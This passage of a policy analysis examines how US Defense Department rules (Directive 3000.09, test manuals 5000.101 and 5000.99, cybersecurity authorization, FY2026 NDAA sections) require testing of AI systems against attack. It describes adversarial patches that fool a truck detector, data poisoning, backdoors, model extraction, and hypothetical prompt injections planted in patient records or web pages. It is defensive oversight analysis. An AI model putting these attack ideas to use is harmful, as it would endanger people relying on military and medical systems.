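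More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three popular language models. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare'* (2025) reports that the participants were volunteers from the military health system. Their instructions were to simulate realistic situations, such as summarising a patient's record or seeking clinical advice, and they used fictional cases to protect real patients. The organisers hid the models' names to prevent bias, and the department didn't disclose them afterwards.

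The exercise produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. The department disclosed little about them except that some concerned demographic bias, which is a serious fault in a medical system but can occur without an attacker. The department defines red-teaming as the use of adversarial techniques to test robustness, but the instructions it described sound closer to ordinary clinical use. An attacker might, for example, hide an instruction in a patient's record telling the model to leave out a drug allergy. The public accounts don't mention whether anyone tried this, so the pilot is better evidence that the CDAO can organise a large test than that the models can withstand attack.

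The number of findings, about four per participant, is also hard to interpret because the department didn't publish the number of prompts. Eight hundred faults would be an alarming 80 percent of 1,000 answers, but 1 percent of 80,000.

A civilian exercise shows how much more a full count can reveal. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical specialists wrote 376 different prompts and collected 1,504 responses. Six medically trained reviewers re-examined the responses and judged 20.1 percent of them inappropriate. The rate was 25.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and 16 percent for GPT-4, two OpenAI language models since superseded by newer ones. But 21.5 percent of the responses that were appropriate with GPT-3.5 became inappropriate with the updated models. An update can therefore introduce new faults even if it lowers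 the overall rate, so a program can't assume that last year's test of its assistant still holds.

The department planned to turn its findings into benchmark datasets, sets of test cases that it can use to evaluate future vendors and tools. The CDAO was also writing a playbook for other parts of the department to run similar exercises. Both could make attack testing cheaper for teams that want it. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) quotes Johnson, who led the pilot for the CDAO, as saying the pilot would help validate ways to reduce risk in systems that "may be deployed in the future".

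As far as the public accounts show, no program had to act on the findings, fix the faults or repeat the test. The findings concerned prospective uses, so there was no deployment to stop. But the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports that an inventory completed in January 2024 found more than 120 active AI projects in military medicine, including some that used language processing to speed up the review of clinical notes. The pilot could have helped projects of that kind, but the agency said only that the findings would play "a crucial role" in shaping policy.

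The department did promise that the two uses would follow all the risk management practices required by M-24-10, a March 2024 White House memorandum on federal use of AI, if they went into service and qualified as covered AI under the memorandum. The CDAO said in its compliance statement that it was not issuing waivers from those practices at the time. But in early April 2025, three months after the department made this promise, the White House revised its policies on the use and purchase of AI, as FedTech's *Building Responsible AI for Agencies* (2025) reported.

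## The autonomous weapons directive: where the Pathway gains force

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the binding rule on weapons that choose or engage targets with some independence. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from November 2012. Deputy Secretary Hicks approved it seven months after she signed the Pathway. The directive requires AI in these weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles and the Pathway. It separately requires testing the weapons against an enemy who adapts, and it requires three senior officials to approve some of them.

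The directive's current text may soon be replaced. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a March summary for Congress, dated the latest update to January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December. A replacement is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because a binding version would have to appear on the official issuances website.

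### One detector on three aircraft

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it doesn't cover the intelligence analyst's AI assistant. It also excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and mines. Whether it covers the truck detector depends on the platform that carries it.

If the detector runs on an unarmed surveillance drone and marks vehicles on a screen, the directive doesn't apply to the drone, even if a gun crew later fires on a vehicle the detector found. If it runs on an armed drone and an operator picks which of the marked vehicles to hit, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. If it guides a munition that circles over a road, finds a truck and dives on it without further human input, the munition is an autonomous weapon.

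| What carries the detector | Must the military design and test it against attack? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed surveillance drone | Not under this directive | No |
| Armed drone whose operator picks each target | Yes | No |
| Munition that picks its own trucks | Yes | Yes, at two points |

Small differences in orders can change a weapon's category. If an operator sends the munition against a particular column of trucks, it is semi-autonomous, because the operator has selected a "specific target group". Sending it against any truck of a certain model doesn't meet that test, because the department doesn't count a general class of vehicle as a specific group. The detector works the same way in both cases, and the same printed patch would defeat it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) treats the lack of agreement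 on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap and argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

### What it means to be consistent with the Pathway

In the Toolkit's guide, the Department of Defense gives the directive as a reason to use the Toolkit. It writes that the directive requires a project to show that it has "plans in place to ensure consistency with" the ethical principles and the Pathway, and that the Toolkit "could be used for this purpose". This is true only of weapons that need senior approval. The AI in every weapon under the directive has to be consistent with the principles and the Pathway, but a program that doesn't need that approval, such as the armed drone's, doesn't have to show anybody a plan for achieving this.

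Requiring a weapon to be consistent with the Pathway is also odd, because the Pathway's 64 tasks, such as creating a test framework, are assigned to offices. Apparently to address this difficulty, the directive tells the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the CDAO to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the Pathway. This instruction repeats much of line of effort 4.2, which has no clear public product.

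In a paragraph on the duties of the military departments, the directive requires their secretaries, the commander of Special Operations Command and the heads of defence agencies to design weapons with "robust AI", in accordance with the Pathway, so that the weapons are "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". It refers to the Pathway's glossary for the meaning of robust AI. A team could previously cite half of that definition after testing its detector only in bad light. The directive joins the two halves with "and", so weapons must satisfy both. The glossary is now part of a binding duty that names adversarial attack, which gives the Pathway more force than the plan for consistency does.

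### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Weapons under the directive must go through verification, which checks that the builders followed the specification; validation, which checks that the result suits its purpose; and realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. This work must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapons function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

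The testing clause in the 2012 directive was shorter and stricter. It required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked against "adaptive adversaries", and it didn't mention countermeasures. Paul Scharre, who annotated the new text for the think tank CNAS (2023), called "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test can ensure that a detector resists every possible adversarial patch. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

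The words "realistic and practicable" let a program ignore far-fetched attacks, such as altering individual pixels inside the drone's camera. The program must still test a printed patch, which soldiers can lay on a truck in a minute. An enemy may be able to compute a good patch even if the model is secret, since Bastian's evaluators fooled a face recognition system with images made on a proxy model. The word "adaptive" also calls for attacks designed around the weapon's defences, such as a blurring filter.

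The rest of the directive makes it hard to argue that "countermeasures" excludes attacks on the machine-learning component. Its definition of failure lists spoofing and "infiltration into the industrial supply chain" as causes. A patch is a form of spoofing, and a saboteur at a labelling firm has infiltrated the supply chain. The section on testing also requires tests to verify that the AI in weapons is robust "according to design requirements", and the design has to resist adversarial attack. Even so, a tester who has always worked on missiles may take "countermeasures" to mean jamming, smoke and inflatable decoys, and could test the munition against all three without trying a patch.

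A program could weaken the duty through the phrase "according to design requirements". If the munition's requirements set a pass mark under a strong attack, testers can fail it for falling short, but an afternoon of testing with a public software library may be enough if the requirements call only for resistance to "known adversarial patches". The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't set any itself.

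### Hidden trucks and wrong targets

Under the directive, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level. An unintended engagement is one in which a weapon strikes people or objects that its users didn't intend to strike. A patch that hides an enemy truck wastes a munition but doesn't cause an unintended engagement. A pattern that makes the detector mistake a bus for a military truck may well cause one. If a program has time to test only one of these attacks, the directive's wording gives it a reason to test the one involving the bus, and there is probably a moral reason too. The clause on functioning as anticipated still covers the hidden truck.

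Most of the evasion examples so far involve hiding objects, and testing for false detections needs different attacks. The APRICOT photographs are of limited use for testing whether a system misses hidden trucks, but they are better suited to testing for false detections.

An enemy could have a strategic motive for this. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the planned rewrite on 12 June 2026. He argued that the United States could lose access to foreign bases if it struck an ally's soldiers or civilians, which raises the risk that adversaries will manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to trigger such incidents (DefenseScoop). He asked whether the department has assessed such efforts (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego) and what would reduce the risk if a revision compressed testing (Gallego, 2026).

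### Updates after the main test

The directive requires the military departments to test any changes made after a weapon's initial operational test. The Congressional Research Service reads it as requiring new tests whenever the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. For a detector that is updated every month, this clearly improves on the Toolkit. But the detailed instructions focus more narrowly on whether an update has degraded "critical safety features", and they leave much to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the department's senior official for operational testing. A poisoned version that misses only striped trucks could pass a safety check if none of the test images contains a stripe.

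Testers must also confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This is a sensible defence against adversarial patches. If crews photograph a new pattern, the contractor can add it to the training images and send out a corrected detector within days. But fast retraining also helps a saboteur, because the contractor has less time to check who supplied the images and whether the labels are right.

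### Who signs, and what they see

Three officials must approve a non-exempt autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. In a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering work. In other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means operational use, so a prototype needs approval before it is sent to a war but not before it is flown in an exercise.

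The officials have to verify seven points each time. Some concern human judgment over the use of force and limits on where and how long the weapon may attack. These are the points that bear most closely on attack and on the Pathway:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy action | Plans for realistic tests that include possible adversary actions | Tests that assess the weapon under such conditions |
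| Tampering and cyberattack | A design that reduces the chance and effects of failure | Protections in place, with monitoring of data inputs and surroundings |
| Principles and Pathway | Plans to ensure consistency | Deployment and use that "will be consistent" |
| Correcting faults | Not a separate point | A demonstration of quick reprogramming |

A working group that includes members from the CDAO and the operational test office supports the officials. Through it, the CDAO, which produced the Toolkit, can ask how a program tested its resistance to attack. But the group has no vote. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told Breaking Defense that senior reviewers are still "ultimately making the call".

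Each official can stop a weapon by withholding approval, in which case the directive's flow chart reads "Do not develop or field the system." Neither the Pathway nor the Toolkit sets any such consequence for failure.

### Exemptions, later changes and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. So are three groups of autonomous weapons:

- those that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, under an operator's supervision;
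- those that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, also under supervision;
- those that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The supervised weapons may target objects but not people. There is a good case for these exemptions, because a ship's crew facing thirty missiles can't choose a response to each, and an official in Washington gains little by reviewing a kind of defence that navies have long used. But the exemptions depend on a weapon's task and supervision, not on how easily an enemy could fool it. A base-defence gun that mistakes friendly drones for hostile ones can avoid the senior review, although the duties to design and test it against attack still apply.

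It is also unclear who decides that a weapon is exempt. The department's acquisition guidance must require someone to document the decision, and the working group advises military departments that ask. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for clarity about who is responsible for the decision. If the program itself decides, whether the weapon gets an outside check depends first on the program's own statement that it is or isn't exempt.

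A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. If an enemy starts printing adversarial patches and the program retrains its munition to cope, the program may need the three signatures again. If the program leaves the munition alone, the directive doesn't seem to require a new review, even though the weapon is now easier to defeat than when officials approved it. Only the required monitoring for changed conditions would then reveal the problem.

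In urgent cases, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the approvals and the evidence for them, but not the separate duties to design and test for resistance to attack. The munition's program would still have to test against an adaptive adversary, though the three officials wouldn't have to see the result. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 now requires notice of each waiver. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the notice has to describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration.

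### A plan is easier to produce than a result

If a weapon reaches the senior review, the program no longer decides alone whether it goes ahead. The weapon can't proceed without the required signatures, so a program manager can't delete an embarrassing answer and move on, as a Toolkit user can.

Before development, the officials can learn only from plans, because there is no finished weapon to test. A plan can still be useful if it commits the program to a hard test. If a program has promised to attack the detector with full knowledge of the model and its filter, and has set a pass mark in advance, it would find it hard to justify testing later with only a downloaded adversarial patch. A plan that promises only "adversarial testing" commits the program to almost nothing, but the directive lets officials approve either kind.

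The clause on the Pathway mostly concerns plans. Even before fielding, officials verify that the use of AI "will be consistent" with the Pathway, which is a prediction. The clauses on testing require more, since officials can hardly verify that tests assessed a weapon under enemy action without looking at the tests. Strictly, though, they need only confirm that the tests assessed the weapon's performance, not that it performed well. A munition that finds 31 percent of trucks when it is under attack could still be approved. Approval might even be right if the munition never strikes the wrong target and commanders have nothing better. Officials would at least know the figure when they decided, provided that someone had run a test hard enough to produce it.

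The Toolkit was supposed to help programs prepare for 3000.09 reviews. Its guide lists a "Supporting Documentation Package for 3000.09 Reviews" among the possible uses, marked "in development". No public version seems to have appeared, though the CDAO may have circulated one inside the department. A good package would cover the details of attack tests, which the SHIELD questions leave out. Without one, a team can submit its SHIELD answers, which may address adversarial attack with only a "yes". Officials can ask for more if they know it is needed.

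### What outsiders know about the reviews

There is almost no public evidence of the reviews. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report quoted by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 version of the directive. At a briefing on 30 January 2023, a defence official declined to say whether any had done so since. That September a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of "any particular weapon system", and in June 2026 the outlet found that the department was still disclosing little on the subject. The department may be keeping reviews secret, or the process may have so many exemptions that few weapons have entered it. Nobody outside the department can tell whether the officials have ever refused a weapon or asked about a patch.

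Supporters see the 2023 version as an orderly route to approval. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the flow chart and the working group made the process easier to use without imposing major new limits on weapons. Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change" when presenting it to reporters and noted that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The supporters have a strong case on paper when it comes to attack, because the directive identifies the danger, requires tests and gives officials outside the program the power to refuse approval.

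Human Rights Watch accepts that the department is serious about having policies and processes, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The group's demand for transparency is hard to dismiss, because although the department has good reason to hide which adversarial patch defeats a munition, an enemy would learn little from the number of weapons reviewed and refused each year.

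Congress has obtained some of this information for itself. The Congressional Research Service describes a law that requires an annual report to the defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The department must also notify the committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. Legislators can use these reports to check whether the review is being used, but they will learn how the weapons performed under attack only if the department includes that information.

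The rewrite could change the review or the tests. Small Wars Journal (2026), in its summary of NSPM-11, describes an update meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities, which is a separate concern from enemy deception. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, takes another approach. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would write the existing review into law and set criteria for testing. It would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, in a year when the Pentagon's budget request cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang described the Senate provisions' path to final passage as uncertain.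 A statute would prevent the department from loosening the testing clause on its own, as it did in 2023 when it replaced "ensure" with "sufficient confidence".

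## Test manuals, security approval and statute: what programs must do anyway

A program that doesn't use the Toolkit must still go through the department's ordinary testing and security approval, and some of those rules now cover attacks on AI. Unlike the autonomous weapons directive, they aren't limited to weapons. The clearest duties concern operational testing, while security approval does much less to protect against a printed adversarial patch. In December 2025 Congress added requirements, most of which are tasks for the Secretary of Defense that will affect programs only later.

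### The December 2024 test rules

Douglas Schmidt, then Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approved the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) on 9 December 2024. The instruction sets policy for operational and live fire testing, replacing the policy on both in the older DoDI 5000.89. According to his office, DOT&E, five manuals of detailed procedure came with it. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records no replacement for the instruction as of April 2026.

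One of the five, DoD Manual 5000.101, covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It applies to AI that comes through the Defense Acquisition System, the department's normal process for developing and buying equipment, and to some systems outside that process, such as missile defence. It therefore covers the truck detector on an unarmed surveillance drone as well as on a munition. It doesn't cover the intelligence analyst's assistant, because it excludes generative AI until test procedures "mature". It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

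The manual's strongest requirements on attack are in its paragraph on live fire testing. Such testing originally examined what happens when real munitions hit a tank or an aircraft, but the department now uses the term for tests against cyberattack and jamming too. For AI systems, live fire testing must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction." Testers must also consider the openings that the system's data, model and sensors give an attacker. Neither the Pathway nor the Toolkit requires anything comparable of programs.

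The glossary defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, for instance to make its results inaccurate, so a printed patch on a truck counts. Some other definitions are poor. Extraction is defined as "retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques", which describes an ordinary use of AI, not the theft of a model. Interrogation is defined as querying an AI system. A tester who knows the field will see from the context that both words refer to attacks, but one who relies on the glossary could type in a few questions and report both attacks as tested.

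The manual's requirements are weaker for testing the model by itself. Such testing "may include" an evaluation of performance "in the presence of adversarial attacks", whereas testing the model inside the complete system is compulsory. This is partly reasonable, because a patch matters only if it works through the drone's real camera. But finding a strong patch takes a long search on the model alone, as in the example of team B and its blurring filter, so a tester who goes straight to the field may have only a weak patch.

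The manual sets no minimum attack strength and no pass mark. But it requires testers to base their work on "the latest advances in science and technology", and a team that used a years-old patch from a public library would have trouble showing that it had done so.

The program manager must also ensure that the test team has the training data, trained models and associated data rights it needs for a strong attack. Testers help the program manager decide what to ask for in contracts, including the model's trained parameters. This partly makes up for the lack of the standard contract clauses that the CDAO planned but apparently never published. A program that signed its contract without such terms may have to buy the access later, probably at a higher price.

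Testers must keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see. The department wants this set to show natural robustness, meaning how a system copes with new and changing conditions. Secrecy would be just as useful in attack testing, because a contractor that has seen the testers' patch can train the detector on it and pass, even though a different patch would fool the detector as easily as before.

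The manual also stands in for some of the test plan templates that the Pathway promised. Each program's test strategy must include data cards and model cards, which are short descriptions of the data and the model, along with metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". These examples don't include accuracy under attack, but the more detailed test plans must account for "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning" among the things that could push a system outside its expected limits.

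### How the manual uses the Toolkit

The manual also gives the Toolkit a role in a binding process. A test strategy must "document and demonstrate alignment" with the five ethical principles, and the manual refers readers to the Toolkit "for specifics". The principles, including the "reliable" principle's call for security testing, also inform the evaluation of whether a system is effective and suitable.

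The manual doesn't make the Toolkit compulsory. A program has to demonstrate alignment, but the manual doesn't require it to complete a SHIELD assessment to do so. The manual's main effect on the Toolkit is that testers are likely to read a program's answers. If the truck program includes its SHIELD answers in its test strategy, testers will see whether item 5.1.3 contains a description of an attack or only a "yes", and they have the standing to ask for more.

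### Who plays the enemy

A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), gives the procedure for testing whether systems survive attack. Each service has an operational test agency that runs the operational tests. The agency is separate from the offices that buy equipment, so its tests aren't self-attestation. The program manager sets up a working group to plan the live fire tests, but its members must include users, specialists in the relevant threats and people from the operational test agency.

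The manual describes two kinds of test. In a cooperative test, testers look for weaknesses under conditions that they agree with the system's owner. In an adversarial test, they act as the enemy while a military unit carries out its mission. For the truck detector, a sensible program would use both:

1. Testers obtain the model and compute patches against it, with the blurring filter included in the search.
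2. They print the best patches and check them against a drone at different heights and in different light.
3. During an exercise, a team playing the enemy lays the sheets on its trucks, and the testers record what the drone's crew misses and whether anyone notices.
4. The contractor retrains the detector, and the testers try again with new patches.

Under the manual, operational testers are to use known and newly discovered vulnerabilities to try to disrupt the mission, and later tests should verify the fixes. The program manager must ensure resources for red teams, for fixing the problems they find and for retesting.

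A program could still follow the manual without testing against a printed patch. Testers must represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action", but intelligence agencies may not have documented any enemy using patches. The manual partly addresses this by telling planners to consider families of threats if they lack details of specific ones. The required red team is a cyber team, whose members may know how to get into the drone's ground station but not how to fool the drone's detector. The manual also repeatedly refers to "AI-based threats", which most naturally means threats that use AI, not threats to AI. It does tell planners, in a table of examples, to "consider adversarial AI/data attacks (e.g., data poisoning)". Testers of a munition can use the firmer wording of Manual 5000.101, but testers of the analyst's assistant have only this general manual, which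 does not exclude generative AI.

The amount of testing depends on a risk assessment, so the forecast of demand for spare tyres would presumably get much less than the munition. This meets the Pathway's objection to uniform requirements, because all programs must test but not to the same extent. It also gives the people who assess the risk considerable influence over how hard the test is.

For programs on a special oversight list, DOT&E must approve the test strategy and the test plans, which it must receive at least 30 days before a test. DOT&E also decides on exceptions to the manuals for those programs. A munition on the list therefore gets two outside checks on its attack testing, because the service's testers run the trial and DOT&E reviews the plan. Programs not on the list get only the service's testers.

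A bad test result doesn't automatically stop a program. Testers report what they found, and the official in charge of the acquisition decides what to do. Section 4171 of Title 10, one of the laws behind the manuals, bars major programs from going beyond low-rate production until they complete initial operational testing, but it doesn't require them to do well in it.

### Advice on developmental testing

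The department relies more on advice for testing during development. The Department of Defense published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and, in September 2025, a companion that covers autonomous systems and summarises the policies that apply to them (Department of Defense, 2025). No rule requires programs to read either document.

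The largest programs get some outside review of their developmental testing. If they are under oversight, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves their developmental test strategies. For other programs under oversight, the Under Secretary gives advice based on an independent analysis of the test data. The Under Secretary's staff could use the approval power to require an attack test that is only a recommendation in the guidebook.

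Live fire testing "will start in the initial stages" of development, with parts and prototypes, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of testing. The duty to include evasion can therefore apply to the truck detector well before it flies on a finished munition. A newer manual, released on 2 March 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*), also makes some developmental testing binding. It covers cyber testing, so it is more likely to help against a break-in at the contractor's servers than against an adversarial patch.

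### Cuts at the test office

DOT&E has lost much of its staff since it issued these rules. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by roughly half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, and ordered an end to its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that no law required. His argument has some merit. The services' own agencies run the operational tests, and a second layer of review takes time, which matters if an enemy changes its tactics every few weeks. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programs properly.

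On attack testing, Reed's worry seems better founded. The cuts didn't change the manuals, and a service test agency still has to include evasion in its live fire tests. But the manuals let the people who write the test plan decide how strong the attack will be, so the rigor of a test depends heavily on whether a reviewer can tell a strong plan from a weak one. That takes specialists, who were already scarce in the department before the cuts. If the number of plans stays the same, each remaining employee has about twice as many to read. The services also want their own programs to succeed, while DOT&E has the least stake of any reviewer in a good result.

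### How an authority to operate works

Like any other system, one that contains AI needs an authority to operate. The governing rule is DoD Instruction 8510.01, which a CDAO page describes as establishing the department's risk management framework for cybersecurity.

A team first judges how much harm would follow if somebody exposed the system's information, altered it or made it unavailable. It then chooses security controls from a standard catalogue to match that level of harm. These include limits on who may log in, encryption and records of changes. An assessor reviews the controls and the evidence, and the authorizing official of that part of the department decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Afterwards the team monitors the system and reviews its controls at least once a year.

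A system may not operate without authorization, so the authorizing official can block it, a power that no Toolkit gate provides. If the team can't fix a serious weakness before deployment, the official can refuse authorization, or can approve the system and justify the decision in a plan that records the remaining risk. The official can also grant a conditional authorization to a system that has skipped steps.

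The AI tailoring guide of July 2025 explains how to apply this process to AI. DoD describes it as guidance and best practices, and cites binding policy where it applies. The guide separates the AI model from the infrastructure, the computers and software that run it. Only the infrastructure needs an authority to operate. The model gets its own, lighter cybersecurity assessment, and the team adds the evidence to the infrastructure's file. That evidence should include where the model came from, how its developers trained it, and the results of scans and tests.

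Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization, although the team must still check that the model brings no unacceptable risk, and the official can ask for a new decision. The poisoned March version of the truck detector could therefore enter service under the January version's approval. The team's check might catch the poisoning if the assessor looks into the source of the labels, but a scan for known software flaws would not.

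Authorization may not catch weak detectors, because the guide also says that "Authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance". DoD adds that performance figures should inform their decisions, and Manual 5000.99 requires program managers to give these officials the results of cyber survivability tests. Suppose a test shows that the detector finds 310 of 1,000 trucks with patches on them. A tester would call that a security failure, since an enemy caused it, but an authorizing official could call it poor performance and leave it to somebody else.

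### Why ordinary controls miss a patch

Most cybersecurity controls protect the path between the sensor and the decision. They are designed on the assumption that an attacker has to get into the system, but someone can attack it from outside by laying a sheet on a truck.

Take the check that nobody has altered an image on its way from the camera to the computer. Write w for the scene, c for the camera and x = c(w) for the image. The system computes a fingerprint H of the image at each end and compares the two:

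H(x received) = H(x sent)

If an intruder changes the image in transit, the fingerprints of the sent and received images differ, and the system can reject it. But a patch δ changes the scene w before the camera c takes the picture, so the camera sends x′ = c(w + δ) and the computer receives exactly x′. The fingerprints match because the image is an unaltered photograph of a truck with a sheet on its roof.

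The other controls are no more useful against this attack. The attacker has no account to lock and leaves no trace in the logs. A vulnerability scanner compares software with a list of published flaws, which won't include a detector's weakness to a certain pattern. The table shows that the controls are much more useful against some other attacks.

| Attack | What ordinary controls can do | What may still get through |
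|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pictures | Restrict and record changes to the data, trace its source | False labels from an approved supplier |
| Tampered model file | Compare the file with the approved copy | A backdoor built in before approval |
| Model copied from a captured drone | Encrypt the model, make the device resist tampering | A copy trained on the device's answers |
| Printed patch on a truck | Watch for unusual behaviour | Most patches, because the image is genuine |
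| Order hidden in a web page | Limit the files and functions that the assistant can use | The order itself, as ordinary text on a permitted page |

The last row matters because the analyst's assistant falls outside Manual 5000.101. Its connection to a foreign news site is authorized, the page is not altered in transit, and the model reads the planted instruction. As with the patch, the attack arrives through an input the system is meant to accept. Access controls can limit the damage, so authorization protects the assistant more than it protects the detector.

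The guide's recommended controls for model development include penetration testing and threat modelling. A team that takes threat modelling seriously would probably think of patches. But each team decides which of the guide's measures are appropriate and feasible, and the authorizing official would have to know about patches to object if the team left them out.

DoD's library of cybersecurity documents still lists the guide. DoD has also announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which includes "threat-informed testing to validate security". This testing could help with adversarial patches if testers draw their threats from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, but it will omit them again if testers use only past network intrusions.

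### What Congress ordered for 2026

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and spending limits. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Three of the act's sections relate to attacks on AI systems.

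| Section | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Department-wide policy on the security of AI | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practice and its gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Security framework for AI contractors, followed by contract rules | None, but a status update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Cross-functional team to oversee the assessment of AI models | 1 June 2026 |
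| 1533 | Standard framework for assessing models | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessment of all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the policy to address threats specific to AI. It lists model serialization attacks (malicious code hidden in a saved model file), model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. The list omits evasion, but it begins with "including", so the department may add it. Another clause calls for standards for testing that ensure resilience against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". This could cover a patch on a truck that fools a detector, if fooling the detector counts as manipulating it, but on a stricter reading the patch manipulates only the truck.

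The statute and the test manual therefore have almost opposite gaps. Manual 5000.101 requires testing against evasion, the detector's main danger, but excludes generative AI. Section 1512 names prompt injection, the assistant's main danger, but not evasion. If the department's policy covers only what the statute lists, the assistant's program will gain the most.

Section 1512 instructs the Secretary, so it places no direct duty on programs until the policy exists. The department appears not to have published a policy under the section by early December 2026, almost six months after the deadline, though it may have issued one with restricted circulation, as the CDAO did with its generative AI guidelines. In August, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described the report to Congress as still due. The section doesn't require the department to publish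 that report, so the lack of a public copy is weak evidence that Congress hasn't received it.

The contractor rules in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) could eventually have more force. The Secretary must create a security framework and then amend the defence procurement rules, "or take other similar action", to make companies follow it. The framework applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and must cover data poisoning, tampering and theft. The truck detector's labelling firm might have to vet its staff and record who labelled each picture, and it could lose work if it refused.

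Where possible, the framework must extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Under that scheme, some contractors assess themselves and others need an outside assessor, so the choice of level will largely determine whether the new rules require more than self-attestation. Congress also told the Secretary to make security proportional to the danger of AI "being stolen or tampered with", but an adversarial patch involves neither. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which is reasonable but also provides a convenient reason for light rules.

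The framework itself has no deadline. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won’t stop bullets* noted that the date for the first status report had passed and argued that the executive branch later determines what such a law means. None of the three sections sets a penalty for missing a date.

The third provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), comes closest to making the Toolkit's subject matter mandatory. It requires a team led by the CDAO's chief to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with procedures for testing, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The Secretary must then use the framework to assess every major AI system. The CDAO could include the Toolkit's questions on attack in this framework, and programs couldn't decline the assessment. But the section doesn't mention attack testing or specify what happens to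 a system that does badly.

It also covers fewer systems than its title suggests. To count as major, an AI system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or other department functions, and be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. An assistant used by 2,000 analysts would probably qualify, but a detector on a munition that 200 soldiers operate would not, even though its mistakes could kill people.

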